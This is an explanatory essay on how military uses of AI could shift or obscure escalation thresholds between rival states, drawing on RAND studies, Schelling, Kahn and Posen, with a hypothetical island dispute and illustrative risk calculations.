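# How AI may change escalation thresholds between states, and how unnoticed changes cause inadvertent escalation

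## What escalation thresholds are and where AI enters

An escalation threshold is a limit on action in a conflict. When it is crossed, a state sees a significant change in the conflict and a reason to respond differently. The clearest example is the first use of a nuclear weapon; others are opening fire in a crisis and sending troops across a recognised border. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War to understand how a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union might grow into a nuclear war, and what might stop it. Interest declined in the 1990s but has since returned. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers are asking whether it will change the thresholds rival states use to judge each other's actions, or make those thresholds harder to see.

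Much of the vocabulary for discussing escalation thresholds comes from *Dangerous Thresholds*, which Forrest Morgan and four colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote for the US Air Force in 2008. The Air Force commissioned the study after a 2004 war game in which escalation ran out of control, surprising both the players and the people running the game.

### What counts as escalation

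RAND defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants". The amount of destruction is a poor guide to whether a conflict has crossed such a threshold. The atomic bomb on Hiroshima did less damage than the firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier, yet leaders in both countries took it as the start of a new phase of the war. American submarines did little harm to Japan's merchant shipping at first and eventually wrecked Japan's economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict.

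On this account, thresholds exist in the minds of the people who hold them, so an outsider cannot identify them from a map or an inventory of weapons. Both sides may share a threshold, as with nuclear use, but one that matters greatly to one government may matter little to the other. In 1995, late in NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the introduction of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

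Governments often don't decide where such limits lie until an event forces them to, so even good espionage can't reveal all of them in advance. RAND gives the example of US leaders, who could not say beforehand how they would respond to the deliberate destruction of American satellites. Limits also shift during a war. A new weapon or target that a state would tolerate while holding its own may seem intolerable once it is losing. Governments do declare some of their thresholds to others, in public or in private, and these are what people usually mean by red lines. However, an opponent may take such a declaration as an admission of weakness.

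In *Understanding Escalation*, Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) kept the 2008 definition and similarly concluded from it that escalatory risk is subjective, depends on perception and cannot be expressed as a single number. They instead offer planners fifteen questions, several of them about how a rival will see an action.

Escalation can also be vertical or horizontal. Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, for instance by using a type of weapon or attacking a class of target that the combatants had so far avoided. Horizontal escalation widens it, by opening a new theatre or drawing in the territory of a neutral state. The common image of a ladder, with steps of rising intensity, fits vertical escalation better. RAND warns against relying too heavily on these labels, because a blockade of an enemy's home coast or an attack on its computer networks may be both.

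### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Suppose two states claim the same island. For years State A has sent unarmed survey ships there, and State B has tolerated them. B's leaders would regard an armed vessel within five miles of the shore as the start of an occupation, but they have never said so publicly. Then an armed patrol boat from A stops three miles offshore.

If A's leaders knew of B's limit and sent the boat across it to show resolve, the escalation is deliberate. If they sent the boat there believing B would see it as another routine visit, the escalation is inadvertent, because they intended the act but did not realize it crossed B's limit. If they ordered the boat to stay ten miles out and a navigation fault or a reckless captain brought it in, the escalation is accidental, because they never intended the act.

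The boat is in the same place in every version, so B's leaders have to guess why it is there. If it got there by accident, they will probably guess wrong. RAND observes that the injured side typically takes a mistake for a deliberate act and escalates in response, so a broken instrument on the boat can lead B to escalate deliberately.

Each kind of escalation also calls for different precautions. Deliberate escalation may be deterred by threats of punishment, or by defences good enough to make the attempt pointless. Neither helps against inadvertent escalation, because leaders do not realise they are choosing to escalate. They need information about the other side's limits. Preventing accidents requires training, clear rules on when forces may fire, and commanders who control their units. These measures can conflict. Forces that stand ready to respond quickly are more prone to accidents,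 and reassurances meant to prevent a misunderstanding may persuade a rival that it can safely push further.

Recent writing on AI often uses these terms more loosely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "inadvertent escalation" for cases in which autonomous systems misidentify a target or attack a great power's forces without authority, which are accidents under RAND's definitions. The distinction matters in practice because a better sensor would reduce misidentification, but no sensor would show A's leaders where B has drawn its line. *AI and International Security* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), keeps the older usage, in which escalation is accidental when a weapon is used incorrectly and inadvertent when one side takes an action it thinks is harmless but the other side thinks is significant.

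Some cases fit more than one category, however carefully the categories are defined. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) imagines a third party that disguises its identity and hacks a state's nuclear command system. The state thinks a rival is preparing a first strike and reacts accordingly, though the rival has done nothing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a case in which leaders act on bad information from a poorly trained AI system. CSET classes the result as inadvertent, but it could also be called partly accidental, since the leaders intended their actions but took them because of a malfunction.

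UNIDIR notes that accidental wars and inadvertent escalation have been relatively rare, and that leaders under great tension have more often than not looked for a way out.

### How a threshold can change

B's limit at the island moves down if its leaders start to object to something they used to tolerate, such as an unarmed survey ship. It moves up if they come to tolerate something they would once have responded to, such as the armed patrol boat. It becomes harder to locate if A replaces the patrol boat with an uncrewed one carrying the same gun and nobody in either capital has considered whether that crosses the limit, because B's leaders may not know their own view until the vessel arrives.

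Thresholds shifted in this way before AI. Germany's unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant ships caused a sensation in the First World War. By the Second, as RAND recounts, the world no longer expected submarines to follow the old rules, and similar campaigns by Germany and the United States did not look dramatically escalatory. That threshold had risen until it almost disappeared. Precision-guided weapons, by contrast, lowered the threshold for damage to cities. When bombers could seldom hit a factory without hitting the city around it, heavy damage to cities was a normal result of attacking industry. Once bombers could be selective, the same damage began to look like a choice, and so a more serious escalation.

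The phrase "lowering the threshold" has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. At UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2023, Pakistan warned that such weapons would "lower the threshold for nations to start wars", because the states using them would risk few or none of their own soldiers. Two months later, fourteen other states put a similar warning into a draft treaty text. UNIDIR reproduces both passages, which concern a state's own readiness to use force. RAND uses "threshold" to describe how whoever is judging an act decides to respond to it. The two can change independently. For example, a government with uncrewed boats may send them out more freely, while a neighbouring government may react calmly or badly to their arrival.

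### The uses of AI that matter

When governments judge how provocative a weapon is, they consider who or what aimed it as well as the damage it does. During the Bosnian campaign, Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft because it considered them highly escalatory. This dismayed US commanders, who, RAND reports, saw little political difference between dropping a 2,000-pound bomb from an F-117 and dropping it from an ordinary F-16. In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) builds a framework around the means states use to apply force, arguing that earlier research had mostly neglected technologies such as drones and cyber operations or had studied them one at a time. If means matter as well as effects, AI can affect a threshold even when it does not make an attack more destructive.

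AI itself is a loose term. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, applies it to tasks that machines perform and that people used to believe required human intelligence, and remarks that people tend to stop calling a program AI once it works. Six uses are relevant to escalation:

- Drones are aircraft, vessels or vehicles with no crew aboard, whether a human pilots them from a distance or software steers them.
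- Decision-support systems analyse information or recommend actions to a human who decides, and Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, find armed forces bringing them increasingly into military decision making.
- AI-aided tracking of nuclear forces combines data from drones, undersea sensors and other sources to follow the mobile launchers and missile submarines that give a state its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.
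- AI agents in cyber operations are models that carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a way into a network, using computer tools with little supervision.
- Automated response means that a system acts as soon as it detects a preset condition, without waiting for a human order.
- The development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, matters because a rival may see a threat in the project itself, before anyone has put the model to military use.

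Automated response comes closest to making a threshold mechanical. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which governments write their red lines into the software of drone fleets. One violation triggers an attack, which violates a deeper limit on the other side, and so on. Such thresholds would be exact, but nobody could reconsider them in time. Such automation does not require AI. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system, on detecting a nuclear attack, would have checked for a response from the General Staff and, if none came, passed launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

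In a wargame for another RAND study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the pace of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which is some evidence that speed alone can cause it. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that militaries want their systems to work and that leaders dislike limiting their own options, especially with nuclear weapons. Both are reasons to doubt that governments will readily hand decisions about escalation to AI.

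Few written limits exist for frontier models. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and suggests that a wide gap in capability could lead to strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. It also predicts that AI will make it harder to attribute hostile acts with confidence. This matters especially for cyber agents, because a state that cannot identify an intruder cannot easily tell who failed to exercise restraint.

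These uses affect thresholds at different points. Drones and cyber agents change the act that a rival has to judge. Decision-support systems and automated response change how states judge such acts and may leave them less time to do so. The tracking of nuclear forces and the race for frontier models affect what a state fears it could lose before any fighting starts.

Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether AI moves the thresholds of rival states, and if so, in which direction. The second is whether failing to notice that a rival's threshold has moved causes escalation that neither side wanted. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the other, because AI might move a threshold in a way that every state notices, and states misjudged each other's thresholds long before AI existed.

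## How rivals come to share a threshold, and what follows when it moves unnoticed

Enemies at war often keep to the same limits without negotiating them. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use their poison gas against each other. In the Korean War, the United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb China, and its opponents did not attack American bases in Japan. Strategists in the 1950s and 1960s asked how such limits form because a nuclear war might leave no time to negotiate new ones. Their answers also help explain how a limit can shift on one side while the other side continues to act as before.

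### Limits that both sides can see

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). Two people who must agree on how to divide $100 without talking will probably both say fifty-fifty. Two commanders who must each choose where to halt, also without talking, will probably both choose the river between their armies. Such a choice works because it stands out and each side can count on the other to notice that, even if another choice would be fairer or more useful. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point and argued that warring states, which can seldom negotiate at length, find their limits in much the same way.

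An unspoken limit therefore has to mark a difference in kind. Two sides can each guess a rule of "no gas", but for "some gas" they would have to settle on the same answers about how much, where and against whom without consulting each other. A rule that allowed gas only to the defender, or only after a warning, might have been fairer, but neither side could have expected the other to choose the same one. Schelling saw similar logic in American help to the French forces in Indochina, which consisted of equipment and no troops. Washington could have added air power and still made clear that it would go no further, but once it had sent some ground troops, it would have had no convincing way to show how many more might follow.

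The participants also have to accept the limits the situation offers, even when these favour one side. A state may keep to such a limit even while losing, because once the limit is gone, nobody can be sure of finding another in time.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons. A small nuclear bomb differs from an equivalent weight of high explosive because everybody believes that it does, and Schelling held that virtually all such thresholds are "fundamentally matters of beliefs and expectations". If every government expects a war to become more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, each will hesitate to cause one. Each will also brace for rapid escalation after one, which may make escalation more likely. Practice strengthens these expectations. Schelling thought that restraint in Korea had done much to set nuclear weapons apart. He added that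 a US government that wanted to be free to use them later would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need.

Rivals share a threshold of this sort only while both governments expect the same thing. Either government can stop expecting it without moving troops or telling anyone. Schelling did not claim to show how often rivals find common limits. On that question, he considered the cases of gas and Korea more persuasive than all his own reasoning, which could only suggest where to look for such limits.

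### Kahn's ladder and the nuclear firebreak

Herman Kahn, one of the best-known nuclear strategists, tried to list the limits one by one. In his earlier work, Prospect recounts, he thought leaders would probably fail to control escalation. By the time *On Escalation* came out in 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union had survived the Cuban missile crisis, and managing a confrontation step by step looked possible. The book's escalation ladder has forty-four rungs and, as The Harvard Crimson (1965) noted, six thresholds. The Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces Kahn's descriptions of the rungs, which fall into seven groups.

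| Group | Rungs | Examples | Limit that a state crosses to enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | None |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Shows of force, mobilisation, harassment | Reluctance to "rock the boat" |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Broken diplomatic relations, large conventional war | Disbelief that nuclear war could happen |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Deliberate use of nuclear weapons |
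| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A demonstration strike on the enemy's territory | Safety of the two homelands |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Attacks on nuclear forces that try to spare cities | The traditional line between peace and war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attacks on cities, ending in uncontrolled "spasm" war | Sparing of cities |

Kahn meant the ladder as a list of options for strategists. In excerpts from the book collected by the Hudson Institute, he stressed that many paths lead from a minor crisis towards all-out war and that none is inevitable.

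Of the six thresholds, the one at nuclear use matters most. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, called it a firebreak, after the strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire from spreading. Kahn agreed that no other line was so clear or so easy to define once a war had begun. But he expected two or three nuclear attacks to leave the threshold too weak to prevent more of them in serious disputes, so he thought uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third attack than after the first. Because the world has no legislature that can replace a broken custom, Kahn advised each side to preserve whatever thresholds exist.

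RAND finds the escalation ladder misleading. Its rungs have a fixed order, but nobody can say in general whether bombing a city with conventional explosives is a bigger step than using gas against a military target. States also escalate without meaning to, which a ladder can't represent because nobody falls up one. RAND prefers the image of a climber on the wall of a treacherous ravine, with the most extreme escalation at the bottom.

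The ladder is still a good way to describe two governments that disagree about which rung they are on. Kahn's example was breaking off diplomatic relations, on rung 10, which the other side might take as a warning that war was near or as only a foolish gesture.

### How a limit wears away

Once one limit on a war is broken, the next has to hold under different conditions. Richard Smoke's *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) includes this in its definition of escalation. An escalating act crosses a "saliency", a conspicuous feature that marks the current limits of the war. The state that crosses it cannot fully know how its act and the enemy's reply will combine, and the combination may tempt both of them across further limits. Kirkus Reviews called the definition "barely penetrable" and complained that Smoke, after studying five past conflicts, gave no clear answer on how to keep a limited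 war limited. Still, the definition adds sequence to Schelling's account, since a government may judge its own next step correctly but misjudge the exchange that follows.

Limits can also erode without any single act crossing them. The US Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, kept part of its force permanently ready for war. Kahn wrote in 1965 that this idea would have met a great deal of criticism about ten years earlier but now met hardly any, "at least in the United States". The alert had built up gradually until it looked like a routine precaution in Washington, but it may not have looked that way in Moscow.

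A rival may deliberately wear down a limit with salami tactics, which *Credible Commitments* describes as steps too small to trigger the response the other side has threatened. Suppose the United States has threatened nuclear war if the Soviet Union invades Western Europe. The Soviet Union might begin by sending military advisers to East Germany, which is plainly not an invasion, and then take further small steps.

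The political scientist Dan Altman has studied the gaps in red lines that let a rival make such moves. Some red lines are imprecise. In the island dispute, if State B forbids a "military presence" near the shore, State A can send an armed coastguard cutter and argue that it isn't military. Others are incomplete. If B forbids only warships, A can send soldiers on fishing boats.

Something similar happened in the 1991 Gulf War. The United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, and Iraq did not use them. It fired Scud missiles at Israel instead. Forrest Morgan points out in *Dancing with the Bear* (2012) that these attacks threatened to widen the war and split the coalition against Iraq.

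A state that exploits a gap in this way knows roughly where the threshold is. A state risks inadvertent escalation when it tries to exploit a gap without realizing that the other side has already closed it.

### How ordinary operations can cross a limit

The standard account of inadvertent escalation comes from the political scientist Barry Posen, who asked in the 1980s how a conventional war in Europe might affect Soviet nuclear forces. NATO would have attacked air-defence radars and hunted Soviet submarines, some of which carried nuclear missiles. NATO considered these actions normal parts of a conventional campaign. According to RAND's summary of the argument, Soviet leaders might have thought they were losing their early warning and their second-strike capability, and used nuclear weapons while they still could.

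Johnson, who has applied the theory of inadvertent escalation to AI, lists the three causes of it that Posen identified: the security dilemma, the fog of war, and offensive strategy and doctrine.

A security dilemma exists when the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Robert Jervis, who wrote the best-known article on the subject, thought the fear of being exploited drives it most strongly. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It also persists during a war, because an attack with a limited, defensive purpose may endanger the forces the enemy needs to survive.

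The fog of war, a phrase that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion in which leaders gather and interpret information during a conflict. In Posen's scenario, NATO would have added to this confusion by destroying radars that helped Soviet leaders tell a limited campaign from the start of a nuclear attack.

In 2008, RAND compared American and Chinese military doctrine, the principles by which each country's armed forces planned to fight. It found that both doctrines stressed surprise, speed and strikes deep inside enemy territory. Neither seemed to account for how an adversary might react in a limited war. Each appeared to be based on the assumption that its own side would dominate the conflict and so suppress any escalation.

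Political leaders may not know what their armed forces' plans commit them to. In 1914 the German chancellor wanted to keep Britain out of the war, but the army's mobilisation plan required seizing Liège in Belgium, a country Britain had a treaty commitment to defend. Nobody outside the army knew about this requirement.

Posen's prediction concerned a war that never took place, so it is untested. Its most useful point is that NATO's own attacks would move the Soviet threshold during the war. A government that had correctly judged in peacetime what would provoke Moscow would soon have been relying on outdated information.

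### The argument in five links

These theories can be combined into one argument about how a threshold that moves unnoticed leads to escalation. Suppose State B has long tolerated State A's survey ships at the disputed island but now secretly stations missiles there.

1. A threshold moves. B's leaders start to regard any ship with good sensors as a spy.
2. The rival does not know. B is hiding the missiles, so it has not explained why its attitude has changed.
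3. The rival acts in the gap between the old threshold and the new one. A sends its usual survey ship.
4. The offended state reads the act as intended. B concludes that A has learned of the missiles and is locating them for an attack.
5. The offended state responds instead of absorbing the offence. B fires on the ship.

The argument depends on all five. Of Posen's causes, a security dilemma can move B's threshold, offensive doctrine can push A into the gap, and the fog of war makes it harder for A to learn of the change and for B to judge the voyage.

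A threshold is least likely to move if it marks a difference in kind and both sides have an interest in preserving it, as with the nuclear firebreak. It moves more easily if it is a matter of degree, such as how near a ship may come or how good its sensors may be. B could also have prevented the episode by leaving its missiles on the mainland.

Information breaks the second link, because A would probably keep its ship at home if it knew of the change. Morgan makes this the basis of a policy called threshold management, which includes clarifying each side's stakes and thresholds. RAND wants intelligence analysts to look for an enemy's thresholds before a crisis and throughout a conflict.

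The two sides can come to share a threshold without negotiating. Schelling imagines two parachutists who may have to find each other on the ground. If one of them idly remarks, before the plane fails, that the highest hill would be a good place to meet, the other will go there, even if the idea seemed stupid at the time. In the same way, B could announce a ten-mile limit around the island without A's agreement. An announcement won't help if B's leaders have never worked out their own position. Kahn worried that even in a nuclear war, a government might attack cities simply because it had never thought about what it was doing.

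A rival that doesn't know the threshold has moved may still avoid crossing it if it stays well short of where it believes the threshold is. States have reasons to leave such a margin. Schelling thought a government might accept a limited defeat rather than be the first to break the rules. But competition pushes states to narrow the margin, because a state that always stops far short of the threshold gives up whatever it might have gained by going closer.

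How B interprets the intent behind the voyage depends on what else it can find out. Bernard Brodie held in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* that it should not be difficult to tell a probe from determined aggression. That is plausible for an invasion, which takes visible preparation, but less so for a ship that has made the same voyage twenty times and that B has only just begun to fear. RAND has also observed that the injured side tends to take a mistake for a deliberate act, which counts against Brodie's claim.

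B could ask, if it had a quick way to do so. Schelling warned that in a limited nuclear war the two sides might have only a brief moment to decide whether any limits still held, and might lose it to twelve hours of confusion about how to make contact.

The final link is a decision by B's leaders, and *Arms and Influence* separates two reasons for responding. The first is military, when the act has changed the balance and the state must respond to avoid losing. The second is to punish a breach of the rules or warn against another. Syrian artillery had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and Israel had always replied with ground fire. When Syrian artillery fired on Israeli civilians in late 1964, Israel responded with aircraft, partly because Syria had broken with custom.

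A government that only wants to punish a breach can more easily settle for a protest or a reply in kind. B would lose little by only protesting about a survey ship. But if B believes the ship has found its missiles, it also has a military reason to act.

Kahn found some evidence that people expect restraint at this point. In the mid-1960s he asked audiences how President Johnson would respond if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Almost nobody said Johnson would launch an all-out attack, and the great majority suggested using the hotline to Moscow. Kahn recalled that audiences had answered differently five years earlier. Lecture audiences don't bear a president's responsibilities, so the change is better evidence of a shift in opinion than of what a government would do.

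### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the risk of inadvertent escalation depends on whether the rival knows the threshold has moved. The numbers have to be invented because nobody can measure a real threshold this way.

In a simple model, every act has a score for how provocative it is, and an act crosses B's threshold if its score is higher than the threshold. A cannot see the threshold, but believes that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 6. A wants to press as hard as it can while running a 5% risk of crossing. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so A acts at 60 − 1.645 × 6, or about 50. B's actual threshold varies from crisis to crisis around its true mean, also with a standard deviation of 6.

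| Illustrative case | A's estimate (mean, standard deviation) | A acts at about | True mean | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 60, 6 | 50 | 60 | 5% |
| The threshold fell and A does not know | 60, 6 | 50 | 48 | 64% |
| The threshold fell and A knows | 48, 6 | 38 | 48 | 5% |
| The threshold fell and A suspects some change | 60, 12 | 40 | 48 | 10% |
| The threshold stayed put and A believes it rose | 72, 6 | 62 | 60 | 64% |
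| The threshold rose and A does not know | 60, 6 | 50 | 72 | Under 0.1% |

The added risk comes from A overestimating B's threshold. A steep fall in the threshold adds no risk if A knows about it, because A then acts more gently, at 38, and the chance of crossing stays at 5%. If A misses the fall, the chance rises to 64%. It is also 64% if B's threshold has not moved but A wrongly believes that B has become more tolerant.

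In general, the chance of crossing the threshold is Φ(d/σ − 1.645), where d is how far A overestimates the threshold, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. An overestimate of one standard deviation, or 6 points, raises the chance from 5% to 26%, and an overestimate of two raises it to 64%. Underestimates don't cause crossings. If the threshold rises to 72 and A doesn't notice, A holds back more than it needs to.

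If A suspects that something has changed but cannot tell what, it can still get part of the benefit of knowing by doubling its standard deviation to 12. It then acts at 40, and the chance of crossing the threshold is about 10%. This means A gives up ten points of pressure on B, even if nothing has changed.

The chance of escalation would be lower than these chances of crossing a threshold. If B judged half of all crossings to be deliberate and answered half of those with force, a 64% chance of crossing would mean a 16% chance of a forceful response.

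### Whether rivals find out in time

The most serious objection to the argument is that real states usually approach a limit gradually, sending signals and learning from the responses, whereas in the worked example A acts once, without knowing where the limit is.

Probing makes a crossing smaller but no less likely. Suppose B's threshold has fallen to a mean of 48 and A, unaware of this, moves up to 50 one point at a time instead of jumping there. A is just as likely to cross the threshold, but it will be at most one point over when it does, compared with an average of between five and six points if it had jumped. It can also stop as soon as B objects, and B can absorb a small offence more easily. Probing helps much less with all-or-nothing limits, such as the one on nuclear weapons, because no first use is small enough to be a safe test.

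Signals are only useful if the other side understands them. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) argues that Schelling was wrong to believe each side could tell, without much ambiguity, what the other meant by using force. On Schelling's view, if the United States destroyed a quarter of Hanoi and spared the rest, the North Vietnamese would recognise both its power to destroy the rest and its lack of malice.

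After American air strikes on North Vietnam in August 1964, nearly all the senators on two key committees thought the action well judged. But Schelling remarked that the critics who mattered most were the North Vietnamese and the Chinese, who had the next move. He also advised John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, on the war. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* presumes that his theories helped shape McNaughton's expectations of the 1965 bombing campaign, though Schelling later denied any direct influence on US policy.

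Rivals learn each other's thresholds through repeated encounters. Syria and Israel each knew what the other treated as routine because they had exchanged fire many times. When Schelling wrote about the nuclear threshold, the world had had about two decades to get used to it. States have no such experience with a new weapon, or with a new fear about an old one. The five-link argument is therefore most convincing where a threshold has moved quickly and recently between governments that seldom talk, and much weaker for old rivals in daily contact.

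### The case for and against vague thresholds

States could reduce the danger of a rival's ignorance by publishing their thresholds, but governments often prefer not to, and they have some good reasons.

A rival that knows exactly where a state's threshold lies knows how far it can safely go, which makes salami tactics easier. In the worked example, A stops at 50 when it has a good idea of B's threshold, but at 40 when the standard deviation of its estimate is twice as large, so B benefits from A's uncertainty. Kahn thought that fear of an overreaction deters escalation more than the harm from the escalation itself does, and a rival has more reason for that fear when it sees no clear limit.

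A government that publishes a threshold also limits its own actions, which RAND notes is true of most measures states use to reinforce thresholds.

The rival also has to believe that the state will defend the line. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasts two British threats. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had calculated whether it was the right policy. But going to war over Poland was a choice that Britain might have made differently, and a country has to work to make such threats convincing. If it draws a clear line around something it might not fight for, it risks humiliation or an unwanted war.

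Schelling also describes a state that gains by keeping the limits of a future war unclear. American willingness to answer a local attack with nuclear weapons depended on confidence that the exchange would stay limited. The Soviet Union could undermine that confidence by refusing to discuss limits. Both countries would then be worse off if war came, but the United States would be less willing to respond to a local attack with nuclear weapons.

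The main counterargument is that nobody can coordinate on a limit they can't identify. In 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would deter aggression by being ready to respond at places and with means of its own choosing. Morgan recounts that critics immediately questioned whether Moscow would believe a threat to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons. Schelling argued instead that if a state retaliates wherever and however it likes, its target may not be able to tell what limits the retaliation is meant to observe, and so can't keep to them.

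A vague threshold protects both sides if the rival knows it is vague, because a government aware of its own uncertainty will leave a wide margin. A rival that feels sure of an old estimate leaves only the usual margin, and nothing about a vague threshold would correct its mistake. A therefore gives B the ten points of extra caution only if A doubts its estimate of B's threshold.

A state can also be clear about which act it forbids but vague about the punishment. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States clearly warned Iraq not to use chemical weapons but only implied that it might respond with nuclear weapons. Morgan presumes that this implied threat deterred Saddam Hussein. According to RAND, such warnings both clarify a threshold and deter.

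This works less well for a state with something to hide. If B suddenly announced a ten-mile limit around an island where it had tolerated survey ships for years, A would want to know what B had put there.

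## How military AI could lower, raise or blur thresholds

In Posen's scenario, which did not involve AI, ordinary NATO operations convince Soviet leaders that a nuclear attack is coming. In 2021 Johnson asked what AI would add to each of Posen's three causes of inadvertent escalation. It could worsen the security dilemma, because a conventional weapon guided by AI may threaten a rival's nuclear forces even if its owner wants it for defence. The rival's alarmed response may then look like unprovoked hostility. AI could add to the fog of war by giving leaders more information, some of it forged, and less time to sort it. It could also make offensive doctrines more dangerous by providing new ways to find and disable nuclear forces.

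Johnson concludes that AI may add rungs to the escalation ladder and shortcuts between them. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he stresses that rivals lack a common understanding of where AI-enhanced weapons belong on the ladder, so each may misjudge how the other will interpret the use of these weapons.

Nearly all of this is theory, and Johnson describes the effect of new disinformation techniques on a nuclear crisis as untested. His three headings group uses of AI that may raise thresholds with uses that may lower them. These uses are easier to judge separately, by tracing how each change in technology could affect the decision to respond.

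### Machines without crews

If State B sinks a crewed patrol boat off the disputed island, State A's government has to answer for dead or captured sailors. If the boat is uncrewed, A loses some money, and it may settle for a protest where it would once have fired back. In that case, A's threshold for responding to an attack on its own forces has risen. But both governments can foresee this. A may send uncrewed boats closer to the shore and more often because it has less to lose, and B may shoot sooner because it expects a milder reply.

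In articles that CSET reviewed, some Chinese experts forecast that drones and intelligent munitions would lower escalation thresholds by reducing the costs of signalling and of deploying force.

Whether the island becomes safer depends on how much the risk of each voyage falls and how many more voyages A makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A sends a crewed boat five times a year and that each voyage has a 10% chance of causing a serious clash. The chance of at least one clash a year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If uncrewed boats cut the risk to 4% a voyage but A sends them twenty times a year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The yearly risk would be the same as with crewed boats if A made about thirteen uncrewed voyages.

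Inadvertent escalation becomes more likely if A assumes that B has relaxed as well. B's leaders may find an armed boat near their shore just as threatening without a crew. A would then be overestimating B's threshold, the mistake that made crossings much more likely in the earlier worked example. B can make a similar mistake if it assumes that losing any drone matters little to A, and shoots down one that A relies on to watch for an attack.

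Saving soldiers' lives may matter less to decisions about force than this argument assumes. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. This finding concerns one public's willingness to start an intervention. How a government responds to losing a drone is a separate question, which wargames and surveys have tested more directly.

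### Dependence on data centres, sensors and links

A force that relies on AI also relies on the data centres that run it, the sensors that supply it and the links between them. Johnson connects this dependence to the capability/vulnerability paradox in international relations. When a state's military power depends on a resource that an enemy can exploit or cut off, both sides have a reason to strike first. The enemy can win a large advantage by attacking the resource, and the owner may want to act before losing it.

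Suppose B withdraws the lookouts from its island and installs software on the mainland that monitors the surrounding sea, using data sent from sensors on buoys through a single undersea cable. A's trawlers have snagged B's cables for years, and B has always sent A the repair bill. Now a severed cable would blind the island's defences, so B has a military reason to respond to what it used to treat as a nuisance. A knows where the cable is but doesn't know that B's defences now depend on it.

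The civilian uses of AI make such changes harder to notice. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that private companies lead the development of advanced AI for both civilian and military purposes. A data centre that A regards as a commercial target may also serve B's armed forces. Lonergan suggests that a state could influence a rival by credibly threatening the energy supplies, facilities and chips that the rival's AI progress depends on. Mutual assured AI malfunction is a proposed strategy based on this kind of sabotage.

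An intruder can also provoke a response without destroying anything. CSET's brief on AI failures describes leaders who discover that someone has compromised one of their AI systems. They no longer know whether important weapons will work or survive, and if war seems close, they may escalate deliberately while they still can. The discovery would raise the same doubts even if the intruder had only meant to read files.

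B could avoid much of this by keeping its lookouts, and military analysts in both the United States and China advise against too much dependence of this kind. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the US military use AI in ways that draw on cyber resilience and on mission command, the practice of letting subordinates decide how to carry out their orders. Units that work this way can keep fighting when their links fail. The Jamestown Foundation reports that analysts writing in a Chinese journal recommend more redundancy in information networks, and infrastructure that is less predictable and harder to map. Redundancy makes any single loss matter less, so a threshold is less likely to fall. Making infrastructure harder to map can also backfire, because a rival that can't tell which facilities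 are vital can't take care to avoid them.

### Tracking hidden nuclear forces

Mobile missile launchers and missile submarines survive by being hard to find. If AI can locate them, a rival that once used flights along the coast to count launchers might now use the same flights to target them. Leaders of the state that owns the launchers may begin to treat such a flight as the first step of a counterforce strike, even though the aircraft and its route have not changed.

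*Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (Hersman, 2020) gives the example of the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone. The United States first intended the drone to support its forces in peacetime and conventional war. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have suggested that increasingly capable drones like this could also help track a small country's mobile missiles. A commander who sends one to look for conventional launchers may not realise that the government below sees the flight as a search for its nuclear missiles.

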